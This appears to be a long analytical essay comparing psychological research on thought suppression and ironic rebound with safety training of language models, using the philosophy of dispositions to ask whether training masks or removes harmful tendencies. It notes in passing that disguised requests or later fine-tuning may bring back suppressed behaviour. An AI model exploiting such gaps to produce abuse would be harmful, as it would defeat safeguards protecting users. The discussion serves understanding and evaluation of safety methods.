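# Ironic rebound and the limits of suppressing unwanted dispositions

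## What it means to suppress a propensity

Ironic rebound occurs when a person stops suppressing an unwanted thought and it returns more strongly than if they had never suppressed it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, first with harmless thoughts, such as those of white bears, and later with prejudiced ones. It is part of a wider question about what happens to a bad tendency when someone keeps it from showing.

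In *Out of mind but back in sight*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994) showed people a photograph of a skinhead and asked them to describe a typical day in his life. They told some participants to avoid stereotypes. A company that builds a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) also tries to suppress an unwanted tendency. The model has learned from a large amount of text, some of it vicious or dangerous, and without further training it can write more of the same. So the company trains it until it refuses, for example, to write an abusive joke about an ethnic group.

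Suppose both attempts work, so that the skinhead is described without stereotypes and the joke is never made. The tendency may be gone, or it may only be suppressed, and suppressing it might make it worse.

A disposition, or propensity, is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A short-tempered man is still short-tempered while asleep, and shouting at a waiter is a manifestation of his temper. Suppression is any attempt to stop a disposition from showing. It masks the disposition if it blocks the behaviour but leaves the disposition intact. Removal is the loss of the disposition itself, so the behaviour does not return when the suppression is lifted. These definitions don't require a mind, so a language model has a disposition to produce insults if certain prompts would reliably cause it to produce them.

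### Effort, instruction and training

A person who notices a stereotype coming to mind can make an effort to suppress it by turning her attention to something else, even if nobody has asked her to. *Suppression as a Stereotype Control Strategy* (Monteith, Sherman and Devine, 1998) describes people who find stereotyping personally unacceptable and try to suppress stereotypes whenever they notice that they might be biased. Some of these people may have been practicing for years.

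With an instruction, someone else supplies the aim at the time of the task. In a study that Monteith and colleagues recount, the experimenter told people who were writing about a gay couple to "actively try to avoid thinking about the target couple in stereotypic ways". The writers still had to suppress the stereotypes themselves, so in people an instruction works by prompting effort. A hint can prompt the same effort, as when other experimenters only mentioned that a student group concerned with racial equality was running the study.

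A language model receives the instruction as text, along with the request. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, ask a model to describe an arctic environment and add, "Do not mention white bear." That sentence affects what the model writes next but doesn't change the model itself. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a prompt steers the output without updating the parameters, the stored numbers that determine how the model responds.

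Training alters the agent before the occasion arises, so nothing in the conversation has to state the prohibition when a user makes the request. The nearest human equivalents are upbringing and long practice. Monteith and colleagues suggest that suppression, like other mental skills, can become fairly automatic with repetition, in which case effort has gradually turned into something like training.

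There is no good reason to assume that effort, instruction and training have the same effects. Effort requires attention, which wanders. An instruction has to name or describe what it forbids, whereas training can avoid doing so at the time of use. A person can stop trying and a user can delete an instruction, but the change made by safety training stays in the network until further training alters it. Anyone studying what a network does "after suppression" therefore first needs to define when suppression ends.

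The target of suppression also matters. Monteith and colleagues remark that people who avoid stereotypes only to escape disapproval may be engaged in "act" suppression more than "thought" suppression. They worry about expressing the thought, and much less about having it. Ramnauth and Scassellati make a similar distinction for language models. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives may never use the word, but its description could still drift towards cutting boards and chopping if activity related to knives continues inside the network.

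### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they make up most of the model's parameters. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and repeats this until performance improves.

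In the first stage, called pre-training, the developer has the model predict what comes next at each point in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents*, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other candidates. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the model would have assigned a higher probability to what actually came next in the text. A very long run of these adjustments produces what engineers call a base model.

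A base model is trained only to continue text, whether that text is a recipe or abuse. Given the opening of a racist rant, it is likely to continue the rant.

Safety training comes next, as part of a broader stage called post-training that also makes the model useful as an assistant. Developers may train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect people's judgements of the model's answers, then reward the kind people prefer and penalise the kind they reject. Both methods start from the weights that pre-training produced, so safety training usually comes after the disposition it is meant to deal with has formed. It also works mostly by grading output, so a refusal is rewarded whatever internal process produced it.

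The operator can then put further limits around the model. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) mentions specific instructions, human review and filters. A filter that catches an insult before it reaches the user does not change the model's disposition to write it. Safety training does change the model, but it is much harder to tell whether it changes that disposition.

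Other people may train the model again. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, point out that such models often go through more fine-tuning after release. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, perhaps to improve a skill or to suit the model to a particular trade. The people who do it may have no wish at all to undo the safety training. He and colleagues accordingly judge a method of suppression partly by whether the bad behaviour stops at once and partly by whether it stays stopped when someone trains the model on something else. (They also check what the method costs in general ability.)

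Developers try to keep unwanted dispositions from forming in the first place. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes removing harmful material from the text before pre-training begins. But the collections are so large that developers can't easily be sure of catching everything, and some dangerous abilities are also valuable. A model that programs well can help with both ordinary software and cyberattacks. Suppressing dispositions after they form therefore remains a large part of the work.

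### Internal representations and probes

When a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. An internal representation is a pattern in this activity that carries information about a concept, such as polar bears. These patterns form during training because they help with the task.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from the activity. Ramnauth and Scassellati's white bear sentences show how this goes. One set contains the animal, as in "A polar bear stood near the ice shelf." A matched set keeps the scenery and leaves the animal out: "The seal rested beside the frozen shoreline." The researchers pass both sets through the model, record the activity, and fit a formula:

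score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activity numbers, w is a list of weights the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ice and snow appear in both sets, so the probe cannot do well just by detecting cold places.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic for a list of only two values. Suppose the probe has learned w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A bear sentence with activity (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into a score of about 0.82. A seal sentence with activity (0.2, 0.9) gives 0.4 − 0.9 − 1 = −1.5, or a score of about 0.18. If the probe also sorts sentences it wasn't fitted on, the activity very probably carries information about polar bears. Researchers can then use the probe when the output doesn't reveal that information, such as when a model is following an order not to mention the animal.

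A high score proves less than one might hope. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of methods for studying networks, stress that information can be present in the activity without the model ever using it. The probe may also have detected something that only tends to accompany the concept, and an elaborate enough probe can find a "concept" in noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Another is to subtract from the activity the part that lies along w and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, provided that the subtraction removed nothing else. If it does not, the model may still use the information, since the network may hold it in more than one place.

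Representing a concept is also different from having a tendency to act on it. A model has to represent knives to follow an instruction not to mention them, just as a person with no prejudice against skinheads still knows the stereotype. A probe that detects the concept during suppression shows that the model represents it, but offers at most a hint about whether the model would behave badly if the suppression were lifted.

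### Morality learned from examples

The question would matter less for an agent whose morality consisted of stated rules, because someone who disliked a rule could find it and delete it. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into machines, call the use of such rules the top-down approach. They contrast it with a bottom-up approach, in which the machine learns moral behaviour from experience or examples. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) traces the distinction to Allen, Smit and Wallach in 2005. Delphi, the system presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), is deliberately bottom-up. It learns from examples of people's moral judgements and has no code of principles to apply.

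Learning is attractive because it is flexible, but *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) notes that designers have little control over how it happens. A bad tendency acquired this way is not a separate line of code that someone could delete.

People are in much the same position. Monteith and colleagues describe stereotypes as things that children absorb from parents, peers and the media before they can form beliefs from their own experience. Repetition turns the stereotypes into habits. An adult can sincerely reject a stereotype and still respond in line with it out of habit, so the tendency conflicts with her own standards and with the morality her society endorses. Yet she learned the stereotype from the same society that taught her that morality. Similarly, a language model learns from internet text that contains both slurs and condemnations of slurs.

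The obvious and common remedy for an unwanted disposition is to suppress it, as when a person tries to banish a thought or a developer trains a model to refuse. If the disposition survives, good conduct depends on the suppression working every time, perhaps in conditions nobody foresaw. This worry applies even to machines without moral understanding. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) may be right to doubt that values inferred from data could ever yield decisions in accordance with human-like moral reasoning, but a system with no moral reasoning can still be disposed to produce insults.

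### Persistence and rebound

Two claims about suppression are easy to confuse. The persistence claim is that suppression leaves the propensity in place. The rebound claim is that suppression strengthens the propensity, so that when suppression ends there is more of the unwanted thought or behaviour than there would have been without it.

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the difference between persistence, rebound, weakening and removal. Suppose that people who have never tried to suppress a stereotype write four stereotyped remarks per page, and that another group suppresses the stereotype for a while, then stops. If the second group also writes four, the propensity has persisted without rebound. Six would be rebound, two would suggest that the propensity had weakened, and zero would at least be compatible with removal. None of these counts can be interpreted this way without the comparison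 group, so the choice of baseline matters.

Rebound implies persistence, since a tendency that has grown stronger is still there. But a tendency can persist without growing stronger, so no amount of evidence that it survives suppression shows that suppression strengthened it. Failing to find rebound also doesn't show that the tendency has gone. Persistence is a reason to stay on guard and not to mistake good behaviour for a cure, whereas rebound would be a reason to suppress less or look for another method.

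Both claims have some initial plausibility for people and for machines. A person who keeps checking whether a thought has come back may keep it active by checking. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) describes a parallel in language models. To follow an instruction not to mention something, a model activates an internal representation of it, which could make the model more likely to mention it. This explanation applies less readily to safety training, because the user's request need not contain any prohibition.

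Ramnauth and Scassellati define the difference using probe scores. A concept's representation has persisted under suppression if the concept scores higher when an instruction forbids it than when the prompt doesn't mention it. They set a harder test for a true white bear effect, which requires the forbidden concept to score higher than it does when the prompt simply asks for it. Even that would strictly be an immediate enhancement effect, an increase in the unwanted thought during suppression. To show rebound in the sense of the skinhead study, researchers would need to measure again after the instruction is removed.

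## Masked, weakened and removed dispositions

A glass that spends fifty years in a cupboard is fragile the whole time, although nothing ever hits it. Its fragility seems to consist in what would happen if something did. Philosophers call the general form of this idea the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M were C to occur.

Here M is the manifestation and C is the condition that sets it off. For a short-tempered man, M is shouting and C is provocation. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed the analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006).

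If this analysis were correct, successful suppression would always remove the disposition, and no disposition could be masked. For example, suppose that after safety training a language model refuses every request for an abusive joke. The model would not write the joke if a user asked, so by this analysis it has no disposition to write it.

### Finks, masks and antidotes

In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample that philosophers had been discussing for years. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so the dead wire would conduct if touched. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it, so the live wire would not conduct. Because a fink changes a disposition in the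 conditions that would have revealed it, what a thing would do does not reliably show how it is disposed beforehand.

David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, argues that the reversed device can work because many dispositions take time to produce their effects. A current takes a moment to electrocute someone, and an ordinary fast circuit breaker can cut it off partway. Lewis is replying to the objection that the device must either kill the wire at the instant of contact, which would involve a kind of causation that nobody has met, or act a moment later and fail because the current has already flowed.

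Mark Johnston had described a different sort of interference, called masking, in 1992. For example, packing material keeps a glass from breaking without making the glass less fragile. Alexander Bird called the same thing an antidote in 1998, as when a drug stops arsenic from killing the person who swallowed it.

Handfield and Bird (2008), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, compare two ways of protecting a house from its own fireplace. In one, a heat detector sets off a sprinkler that douses the fire, removing its tendency to burn the house down. In the other, the detector drops steel plates around the hearth while the fire burns as fiercely as before. The sprinkler is a fink and the plates are an antidote. Some interference is both, as when firefighters soak a burning building, which stops the flames from spreading and makes the building harder to burn. A short-tempered man who leaves the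 room when insulted, and calms down before he can shout, is like the house with the sprinkler. If he stays and keeps quiet while still furious, he is more like the house with the plates.

Behaviour can also appear without the disposition. Handfield and Bird give the example of an iron cooking pot with a grenade and a sensitive detonator fixed to it. The pot breaks when it is hit, but nobody would call it fragile. Philosophers call the grenade a mimic. Similarly, an actor who speaks a bigot's lines, or a language model that translates an insult, may produce offensive words without being disposed to insult anyone. A researcher who only counts such words will therefore sometimes infer a disposition that isn't there.

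### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the conditional but added the supposition that the object keeps the property underlying its disposition. A fragile glass has some property, presumably its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to make it break. Lewis calls this property the causal basis of the disposition. It must be intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself, whatever its surroundings. On his analysis, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if s happened and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r.

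In Lewis's best-known case, a sorcerer is fond of a glass and stands ready to make it unbreakable as soon as anything hits it, but he has not yet done anything to it. The glass would not break if struck, so the simple analysis classes it as sturdy. Yet it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. On Lewis's version of the analysis, the glass is fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept its structure. Martin's live wire likewise counts as live because it would conduct if it kept its free electrons.

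Two details of Lewis's analysis matter for suppression. First, the stimulus s and the property B must together be the complete cause of the response r, as far as x's own properties go. Without this clause, a glass that would gain some missing ingredient of fragility at the moment of impact would already count as fragile. Second, B must be intrinsic to x. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very large brother. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt, but the brother is the dangerous one. Similarly, a disposition that depends on a filter does not belong to the model behind it.

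Masks are harder for Lewis to explain, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when something strikes the box and still doesn't break. He treats this largely as a matter of defining the disposition carefully. A careful definition of a poison would describe a substance that kills people who swallow it *without its antidote*, so the antidote would not be an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply fits poorly with the sorcerer's glass. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, then it differs in disposition from an unpacked duplicate, which is disposed to break when struck. Lewis's argument against the simple analysis assumed that duplicates never differ in this way.

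Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen keep the simple analysis by building the absence of every fink and mask into C, which Lewis wanted to avoid. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, thinks a reworded version of Lewis's formula can handle masks. The disagreement continues, but it doesn't rule out the test that Lewis's idea suggests, which is to leave the basis alone, remove the interference, supply C and see what happens. This is easy with a glass in a box, but with a person or a network it may be very hard to remove the interference without also disturbing the basis.

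### Can a mask lie inside the thing itself?

The packing around a glass and a filter outside a language model are both external masks. But safety training changes the network's own weights, and a woman who holds back a prejudiced remark does so with her own mind. If a mask has to be external, neither the network nor the woman has a masked disposition. A network that reliably refuses to write abuse would have lost its disposition to write it, and the woman would have no disposition to make the remark.

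Choi defends this view, and so do Handfield and Bird. They change the sorcerer story so that he enchants the glass in advance, giving it an intrinsic property that would destroy its brittle structure on impact. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. They make the same point about masks with two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant and stirs the enzyme lactase into his milk as an antidote. Jim's body makes lactase, and we would say that he is not lactose intolerant, rather than that he is intolerant and carries his own antidote.

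Choi also argues that internal masks would have absurd consequences, as Kittle (2015) explains in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but it forms a protective layer of oxide. A healthy bird has the weight that makes things fall, but it can fly. If internal masks exist, it seems that aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to drop out of the sky.

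Randolph Clarke thinks that internal finks and masks are possible. He imagines a strong man who acquires a property that would drain his strength whenever he touched something heavy. Until then, the man is as strong as ever. Clarke also recalls a boyhood game of American football in which he broke clear of the defenders but dropped the ball short of the goal. He was able to run the ball all the way, but his liability to drop it masked that ability on that occasion. Lewis had already allowed that one thing could have two opposite dispositions at once, provided that one of them was finkish.

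Lauren Ashwell (2009) sides with Clarke. In *Desires and Dispositions*, she argues that an object can have conflicting dispositions, and that conflicting desires involve conflicting dispositions to behave. Her example is someone who wants coffee for the taste but also wants to go without it to sleep. This fits the usual picture of self-control, a broadly Aristotelian account that *Resolving Two Tensions in (Neo-)Aristotelian Approaches to Self-control* describes and then criticises. On that account, people can exercise self-control only against a desire that conflicts with their own judgement. If the woman had no disposition to make the prejudiced remark, it would be hard to say what she was controlling.

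Handfield and Bird have a good reply, the privileging problem, which they raise about arithmetic. A man with a poor memory may be disposed to add correctly and also, because he forgets to carry, disposed to give certain wrong answers. If both dispositions count, someone has to explain why the correct one determines which rule he is following. A similar question arises about safety training. A model's tendency from pre-training and its learned refusal both depend on the same network's weights, so someone has to explain why the first is its real disposition and the second only a mask. Which tendency came first cannot settle the matter, since by that standard an adult's manners would only mask the dispositions they had as an infant.

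Some of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which object has the disposition. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium, disposed to melt down, with a fail-safe mechanism that drops boron rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium alone is still disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not, provided the mechanism works. Similarly, a model can have a disposition that the whole product, including its filter, lacks. This distinction helps less with safety training, which adjusts the weights set by pre-training and so may not leave the original model and the safeguard as separate parts.

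Michael Fara has suggested another way to decide, which requires an internal mask to be fairly temporary. Milk lining the stomach may mask someone's tendency to get a stomach-ache from lemons, whereas an operation that lets him digest them removes it. Handfield and Bird doubt that the milk is intrinsic, but say they could accept the amendment. Fara's test would probably count the woman's prejudice as masked, since her effort lapses when she is tired. Safety training is harder to classify, because it may last as long as the model does, or somebody may undo it with an afternoon of fine-tuning. It seems odd for the model's present disposition to depend on which will happen.

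Kittle's proposal is more useful. He argues that "disposed to fall when unsupported" does not pick out a disposition until someone specifies the circumstances. The healthy bird is not disposed to fall in ordinary air, but it plausibly is in a vacuum or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. He also allows for dispositions that show only some of the time. An irascible man may lose his temper half the times someone provokes him. A young footballer might count as able to run the ball all the way if he manages it in 30% of the relevant cases, and as liable to drop it if he does so in 20%. Both can be true of the same boy in the same kind of game because neither requires near certainty.

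The same treatment suits a safety-trained network. It may have almost no tendency to write abuse when a user asks for it plainly, and a strong tendency to write it when the request is disguised. The network can have both tendencies, so there is no need to decide which is the real model. Choi could say that lifting the suppression gives the network a new disposition, and Clarke could say that it uncovers an old one, but both would expect the same output. For studying suppression, it is more convenient to follow Clarke and count an internal block as a mask, as long as one states what would lift it.

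### Four outcomes of suppression

Kittle's percentages also help make sense of weakened dispositions. On the simple analysis, x either would M or would not, so a disposition cannot weaken. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore define a disposition by the proportion of C-cases in which x would M, where C-cases are fully specified ways for C to come about. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of these cases.

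Nobody can examine every case, but researchers can measure how often a behaviour occurs on a sample of occasions. Three rates are needed. Let *n* be the rate among comparable agents who never suppressed the behaviour, *d* the rate during suppression, and *a* the rate after the suppression is lifted. A fourth number, *f*, is the rate in agents that never had the disposition. This is often above zero, because of mimics and scoring mistakes. The possible outcomes are then:

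- Removed: *a* is no higher than *f*.
- Weakened: *a* lies between *f* and *n*.
- Masked: *d* is below *n*, and *a* returns to *n*.
- Rebounding: *a* is higher than *n*.

The table uses invented figures, with *f* at 2%.

| Outcome | Never suppressed (*n*) | During suppression (*d*) | After suppression is lifted (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Weakened | 40% | 2% | 20% |
| Masked | 40% | 2% | 40% |
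| Rebounding | 40% | 2% | 55% |

The middle column is the same in every row. Someone who observes the agents only while suppression is working has no means of telling these outcomes apart, however many observations she makes. All that *d* can show is whether the suppression is effective. (If *d* were above *n*, that would be an immediate enhancement effect.)

The ratio (*a* − *f*) / (*n* − *f*) gives the share of the original tendency that remains. It is 0 in the first row, 1 in the third, 18/38 (about 47%) in the weakened row, and 53/38 (about 139%) in the rebounding row. A weakened disposition can also be masked. The agents in the second row lost about half of their tendency, and suppression hid the rest.

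Chance can make one category look like another. Suppose each rate comes from 200 independent test occasions. If two groups both have a true rate of 40%, their observed rates will differ by five points or more about three times in ten, so an *a* of 45% would be poor evidence of rebound. A gap of fifteen points or more would arise by chance only two or three times in a thousand. Finding no significant difference between *a* and *n* doesn't show that they are equal, because a small study can easily miss a modest rebound or a modest weakening.

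The choice of test cases also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Manley and Wasserman's account that it is extremely difficult to define a proportion of all possible cases, since there are infinitely many and some seem to deserve more weight than others. Experimenters face a practical version of this problem. If they test only blunt requests, a model may score 2% after its instruction is deleted, even though indirect requests would have produced 20%. The result applies only to the kinds of request tested, and it is safest to settle the list of requests before seeing the results.

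The last column is also the hardest to fill in. An experimenter can delete an instruction from a prompt, but she can't easily check that a person told to stop suppressing has stopped. Undoing safety training requires changing the network, and a change large enough to restore the behaviour might have taught the network that behaviour from scratch.

### Compared with what?

The discussion so far has assumed a value for *n*. In experiments with people, this value usually comes from a group whose members think about whatever they like while another group suppresses a target thought. A different comparison group is told to think of the target. One could also look for agents that never acquired the disposition.

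Whether the suppressors' 55% in the bottom row counts as a rebound depends on the comparison group. It is a rebound of 15 points compared with the free-thinking group's 40%. But if a group told to think of the target during the first period scored 65% afterwards (the figures are again invented), the suppressors would be 10 points below that group. Compared with the 2% scored by agents that never had the disposition, the suppressors' 55% shows only that the disposition is present.

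The free-thinking group is the natural comparison for testing whether suppression does more harm than leaving people alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, an instruction to avoid a stereotype also mentions it, and the free group may never have had the stereotype in mind, so the suppressors' higher score could be an effect of the reminder. Second, people in the free group may suppress the stereotype without being told to, like the people Monteith and colleagues describe, and then *n* is not the rate for people who never suppress.

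Telling a group to think of the target controls for the reminder, since both groups hear it named. But deliberately thinking about something for five minutes may make the thought come more readily afterwards, or may leave people bored with it. So if suppressors score below this group, that doesn't show they are better off than if they had been left alone. Ramnauth and Scassellati's two tests for language models use similar baselines, an unmentioned concept and a requested one.

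The right standard for whether a disposition has been removed is a group without it. Among people, such a group is often impossible to find. Few adults, for example, have grown up without learning their society's common stereotypes. Developers of language models, by contrast, can keep a copy of a network from before safety training, a comparison no psychologist has for an individual person. They can also train another network on text from which they have tried to filter harmful material. However, the earlier copy may differ in its general willingness to follow requests as well as in its disposition to write abuse, and filters miss some harmful material.

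### Savings in relearning

Even with a good baseline, a low rate after suppression may be misleading. The disposition may have gone, or it may appear only under conditions that nobody has tried. Hermann Ebbinghaus met a similar problem in his work on memory, published in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and found that he could no longer recite them. Relearning the same lists took him less time than learning them had, which suggests that he retained some memory that the recitation test missed.

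He called the difference savings. If *L* is the effort needed to learn something for the first time, and *R* is the effort needed to relearn it to the same standard, then

savings = (*L* − *R*) / *L* × 100%.

Suppose a list takes 20 repetitions to learn and 12 to relearn. The savings are 8/20, or 40%. If relearning takes as long as learning did, the savings are zero. Ebbinghaus saved about a third of the original work after a day, and about a fifth after a month.

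The choice of baseline also matters. Someone who has spent weeks memorising syllables may have become better at memorising anything. If a new list of equal difficulty now takes them 16 repetitions, the 12 they needed to relearn the old list should be compared with 16, and the savings due to that list fall to 25%. An equivalent test for an unwanted tendency is to teach the behaviour to agents who never had it and to agents who seem to have lost it, and see whether the second group learns faster. Few experimenters would do this to people with a prejudice, but researchers can do it to a copy of a network.

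High savings in relearning are stronger evidence that something survived than that the disposition itself did. What survived may be only a general skill that makes the behaviour easy to pick up, much as a lapsed Spanish speaker learns Italian quickly. The behaviour may also return with a different basis. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis for fragility and gain another. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. Similarly, when a tendency returns after retraining, the retraining may have at least partly rebuilt it. Fast relearning is also not evidence of rebound.

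## Why trying not to think of something can bring it back

Dostoyevsky observed that a person who tries not to think of a polar bear will think of it constantly. Harvard University's *Thought Suppression*, a page on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's research, traces the remark to *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions*, published in 1863. More than a century later, psychologists still had little direct evidence about this effect. One well-known study had found that surgical patients who avoided thinking about their operation beforehand reacted to it more anxiously later. But those patients were already inclined to avoid such thoughts and may have differed from the others in many ways, so isolating the effect of suppression required an experiment in which the researcher decided who would suppress a thought.

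### The white bear experiments

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues studied thought suppression in 34 students at Trinity University in Texas. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and said aloud whatever came to mind. After a practice period, the experimenter told half of them to "try not to think of a white bear" for five minutes, and to ring a bell whenever they said the words or the bear came to mind. For the next five minutes, they were to try to think of a white bear and keep ringing the bell when they did. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

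A second experiment repeated this procedure and added a third group. These students also suppressed the thought first, but the experimenter told them to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. The table gives the average number of times per five-minute period that students in each group reported the bear, by bell, voice or both.

| Group | While trying not to think of it | While trying to think of it |
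|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, suppression first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Experiment 1, expression first | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| Experiment 2, suppression first | 9.2 | 34.1 |
| Experiment 2, expression first | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Experiment 2, suppression first with the Volkswagen | 5.9 | 21.0 |

On average, most groups couldn't go even a minute without thinking of the bear when trying not to. They still thought of it far less than when they were trying to think of it, so these counts show no immediate enhancement effect. The evidence for rebound is in the right-hand column. In the first experiment, students who had just suppressed the bear reported it about a third more often than students asked to think of it from the start. In the second, they reported it more than twice as often.

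The baseline group was told to think of the bear, so both groups had heard it named. No group was left to think freely. The suppressors also began their expression period later, after five more minutes of talking aloud and ringing a bell. That practice might raise their count a little, though boredom would lower it.

Boredom does seem to have affected the other periods. In the first experiment, bell rings per minute fell steadily in every period except expression after suppression, when they rose. In the recordings, many students said they would think of something else, and did so while they kept talking. The bear tended to come back when they finished a sentence and fell silent.

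Thinking of the Volkswagen did not reliably help students suppress thoughts of the bear, but it reduced the later return of those thoughts. This group's average of 21.0 was significantly below the ordinary suppressors' 34.1. The Volkswagen group and the group that expressed first each spent about 65 seconds talking about the bear, compared with about 116 for the ordinary suppressors, although these differences just missed the usual standard of significance.

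In the second experiment, the ordinary suppressors reported more thoughts of the bear than the expression-first group during suppression as well as after it, so they may just have been more willing to report them. Wegner and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that the suppressors spent no more time talking about the bear during suppression. A follow-up by the same laboratory also suggests that willingness to report affects the results. Students who had no practice at talking aloud reported fewer intrusions, perhaps because they were less comfortable admitting to them.

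### Distractors that become reminders

Wegner and colleagues used the Volkswagen to test an explanation they call negative cuing. A student told not to think of a white bear is given nothing to think about instead. She tries thinking about the light switch, but it doesn't hold her attention for long. When she asks herself what she is supposed to be doing, she remembers that she is trying not to think of a white bear, so she moves on to the carpet or her plans for dinner.

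When a student tries to avoid thinking of a bear by thinking of things in the room, each of those things becomes weakly associated with the bear. When the experimenter later invites her to think of bears, the room is full of reminders. A student asked to think of the bear from the start forms few such links, because she stays with zoos, the North Pole and other things already connected with bears.

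If this explanation is right, a single distractor should weaken the rebound by leaving fewer reminders, and on average it did. Students who mentioned the Volkswagen more often should also have thought of the bear less afterwards. They did not, but 17 students are too few to settle the point. The two experiments did not test another prediction, that a student who suppresses the bear in one room and then moves to another should show less rebound because she leaves most of the reminders behind.

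### Ironic process theory

Negative cuing explains what happens after suppression better than what happens during it. In *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), Wegner proposed a more general theory, that any attempt to control one's own mind starts two processes. The operating process searches for mental contents that fit the intended state, which for someone avoiding a white bear means anything but the bear. The monitoring process searches for contents that don't fit, in this case the bear, to check whether the operating process is needed.

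The operating process is conscious and takes effort, while the monitor is unconscious and takes very little. Normally they work together: when the monitor detects the first sign of the bear, the operating process finds a new distraction. But Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, stresses that the monitor does more than detect the thought. Searching for a thought makes it more accessible, so the monitor also makes the bear slightly more likely to come to mind. As long as distraction is working well, it outweighs this effect.

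Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a thought would occur to someone four times in five minutes if she made no attempt to control it. Monitoring adds three occurrences, and distraction at full strength prevents six, which leaves one. Now give her a long number to remember. Monitoring still adds three, but distraction prevents only two, so the thought occurs five times, once more than if she had not tried. If she then stops trying, distraction prevents nothing. Should the effect of monitoring last a little longer than the effort, the thought will occur seven times. (Real effects need not add up so neatly.)

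The theory predicts that while people are suppressing a thought, they will succeed if they have attention to spare but show an immediate enhancement effect under cognitive load. Wegner and Ralph Erber tested this in 1992 with word association. They asked people not to think of a certain word, then had them respond to other words. Under time pressure, people blurted out the forbidden word more often than when they had been told to concentrate on it. *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993) reports a similar reversal. People recalling a happy or sad event could improve or worsen their mood on request, but those who were also rehearsing a nine-digit number ended up in the opposite mood to the one they were aiming for.

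The most distinctive evidence comes from people who were not suppressing anything. If someone is trying to concentrate on a word, her monitor should search for everything except that word, so other words should become more accessible under load. Researchers tested this by asking people to name the colour a word was printed in, which takes longer when the word's meaning catches their attention. As predicted, people concentrating on certain words under load were slower to name the colours of other words. This result is hard to explain by prohibition, since nobody had forbidden those words.

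Wegner acknowledges that the immediate effect appears only sporadically when people report their thoughts, but readily in tasks that measure automatic responses. A slow response to a colour suggests that a word is accessible, though the person may never have consciously thought of it. Ironic process theory could therefore be right about accessibility and still be of little use for predicting how often people have the thoughts they are trying to suppress.

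Ironic process theory's prediction for the period after suppression is not entirely clear. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) gives the usual account, in which the operating process stops and the thought comes back because the monitor has kept it highly accessible. But the monitor served a goal that the person has now dropped. To explain why it still has an effect, the theory must also assume either that the monitor takes time to shut down or that it leaves some activation behind.

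Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, fill the gap by reviving negative cuing. They argue that a person who isn't under cognitive load finds plenty of distractors, which later serve as reminders of the thought. Under load, she finds fewer distractors, but failing to suppress the thought leaves it more accessible. They therefore expect rebound in both cases, but immediate enhancement, where the thought becomes more frequent during suppression, only under load.

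This makes the theory harder to refute, since one mechanism can account for rebound when the other doesn't. Researchers should still be able to tell the two apart. Leftover activation should fade if the person waits a while, whichever room she is in. Associations with the light switch and the carpet should survive the wait but matter much less once she leaves the room.

### Reactance and inferred desire

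Perhaps the students were just reacting to being told what to do. According to Jack Brehm's theory of psychological reactance, restricting someone's freedom makes the forbidden option more attractive. A student told not to think of a white bear would want to think of it, and would do so as soon as she could.

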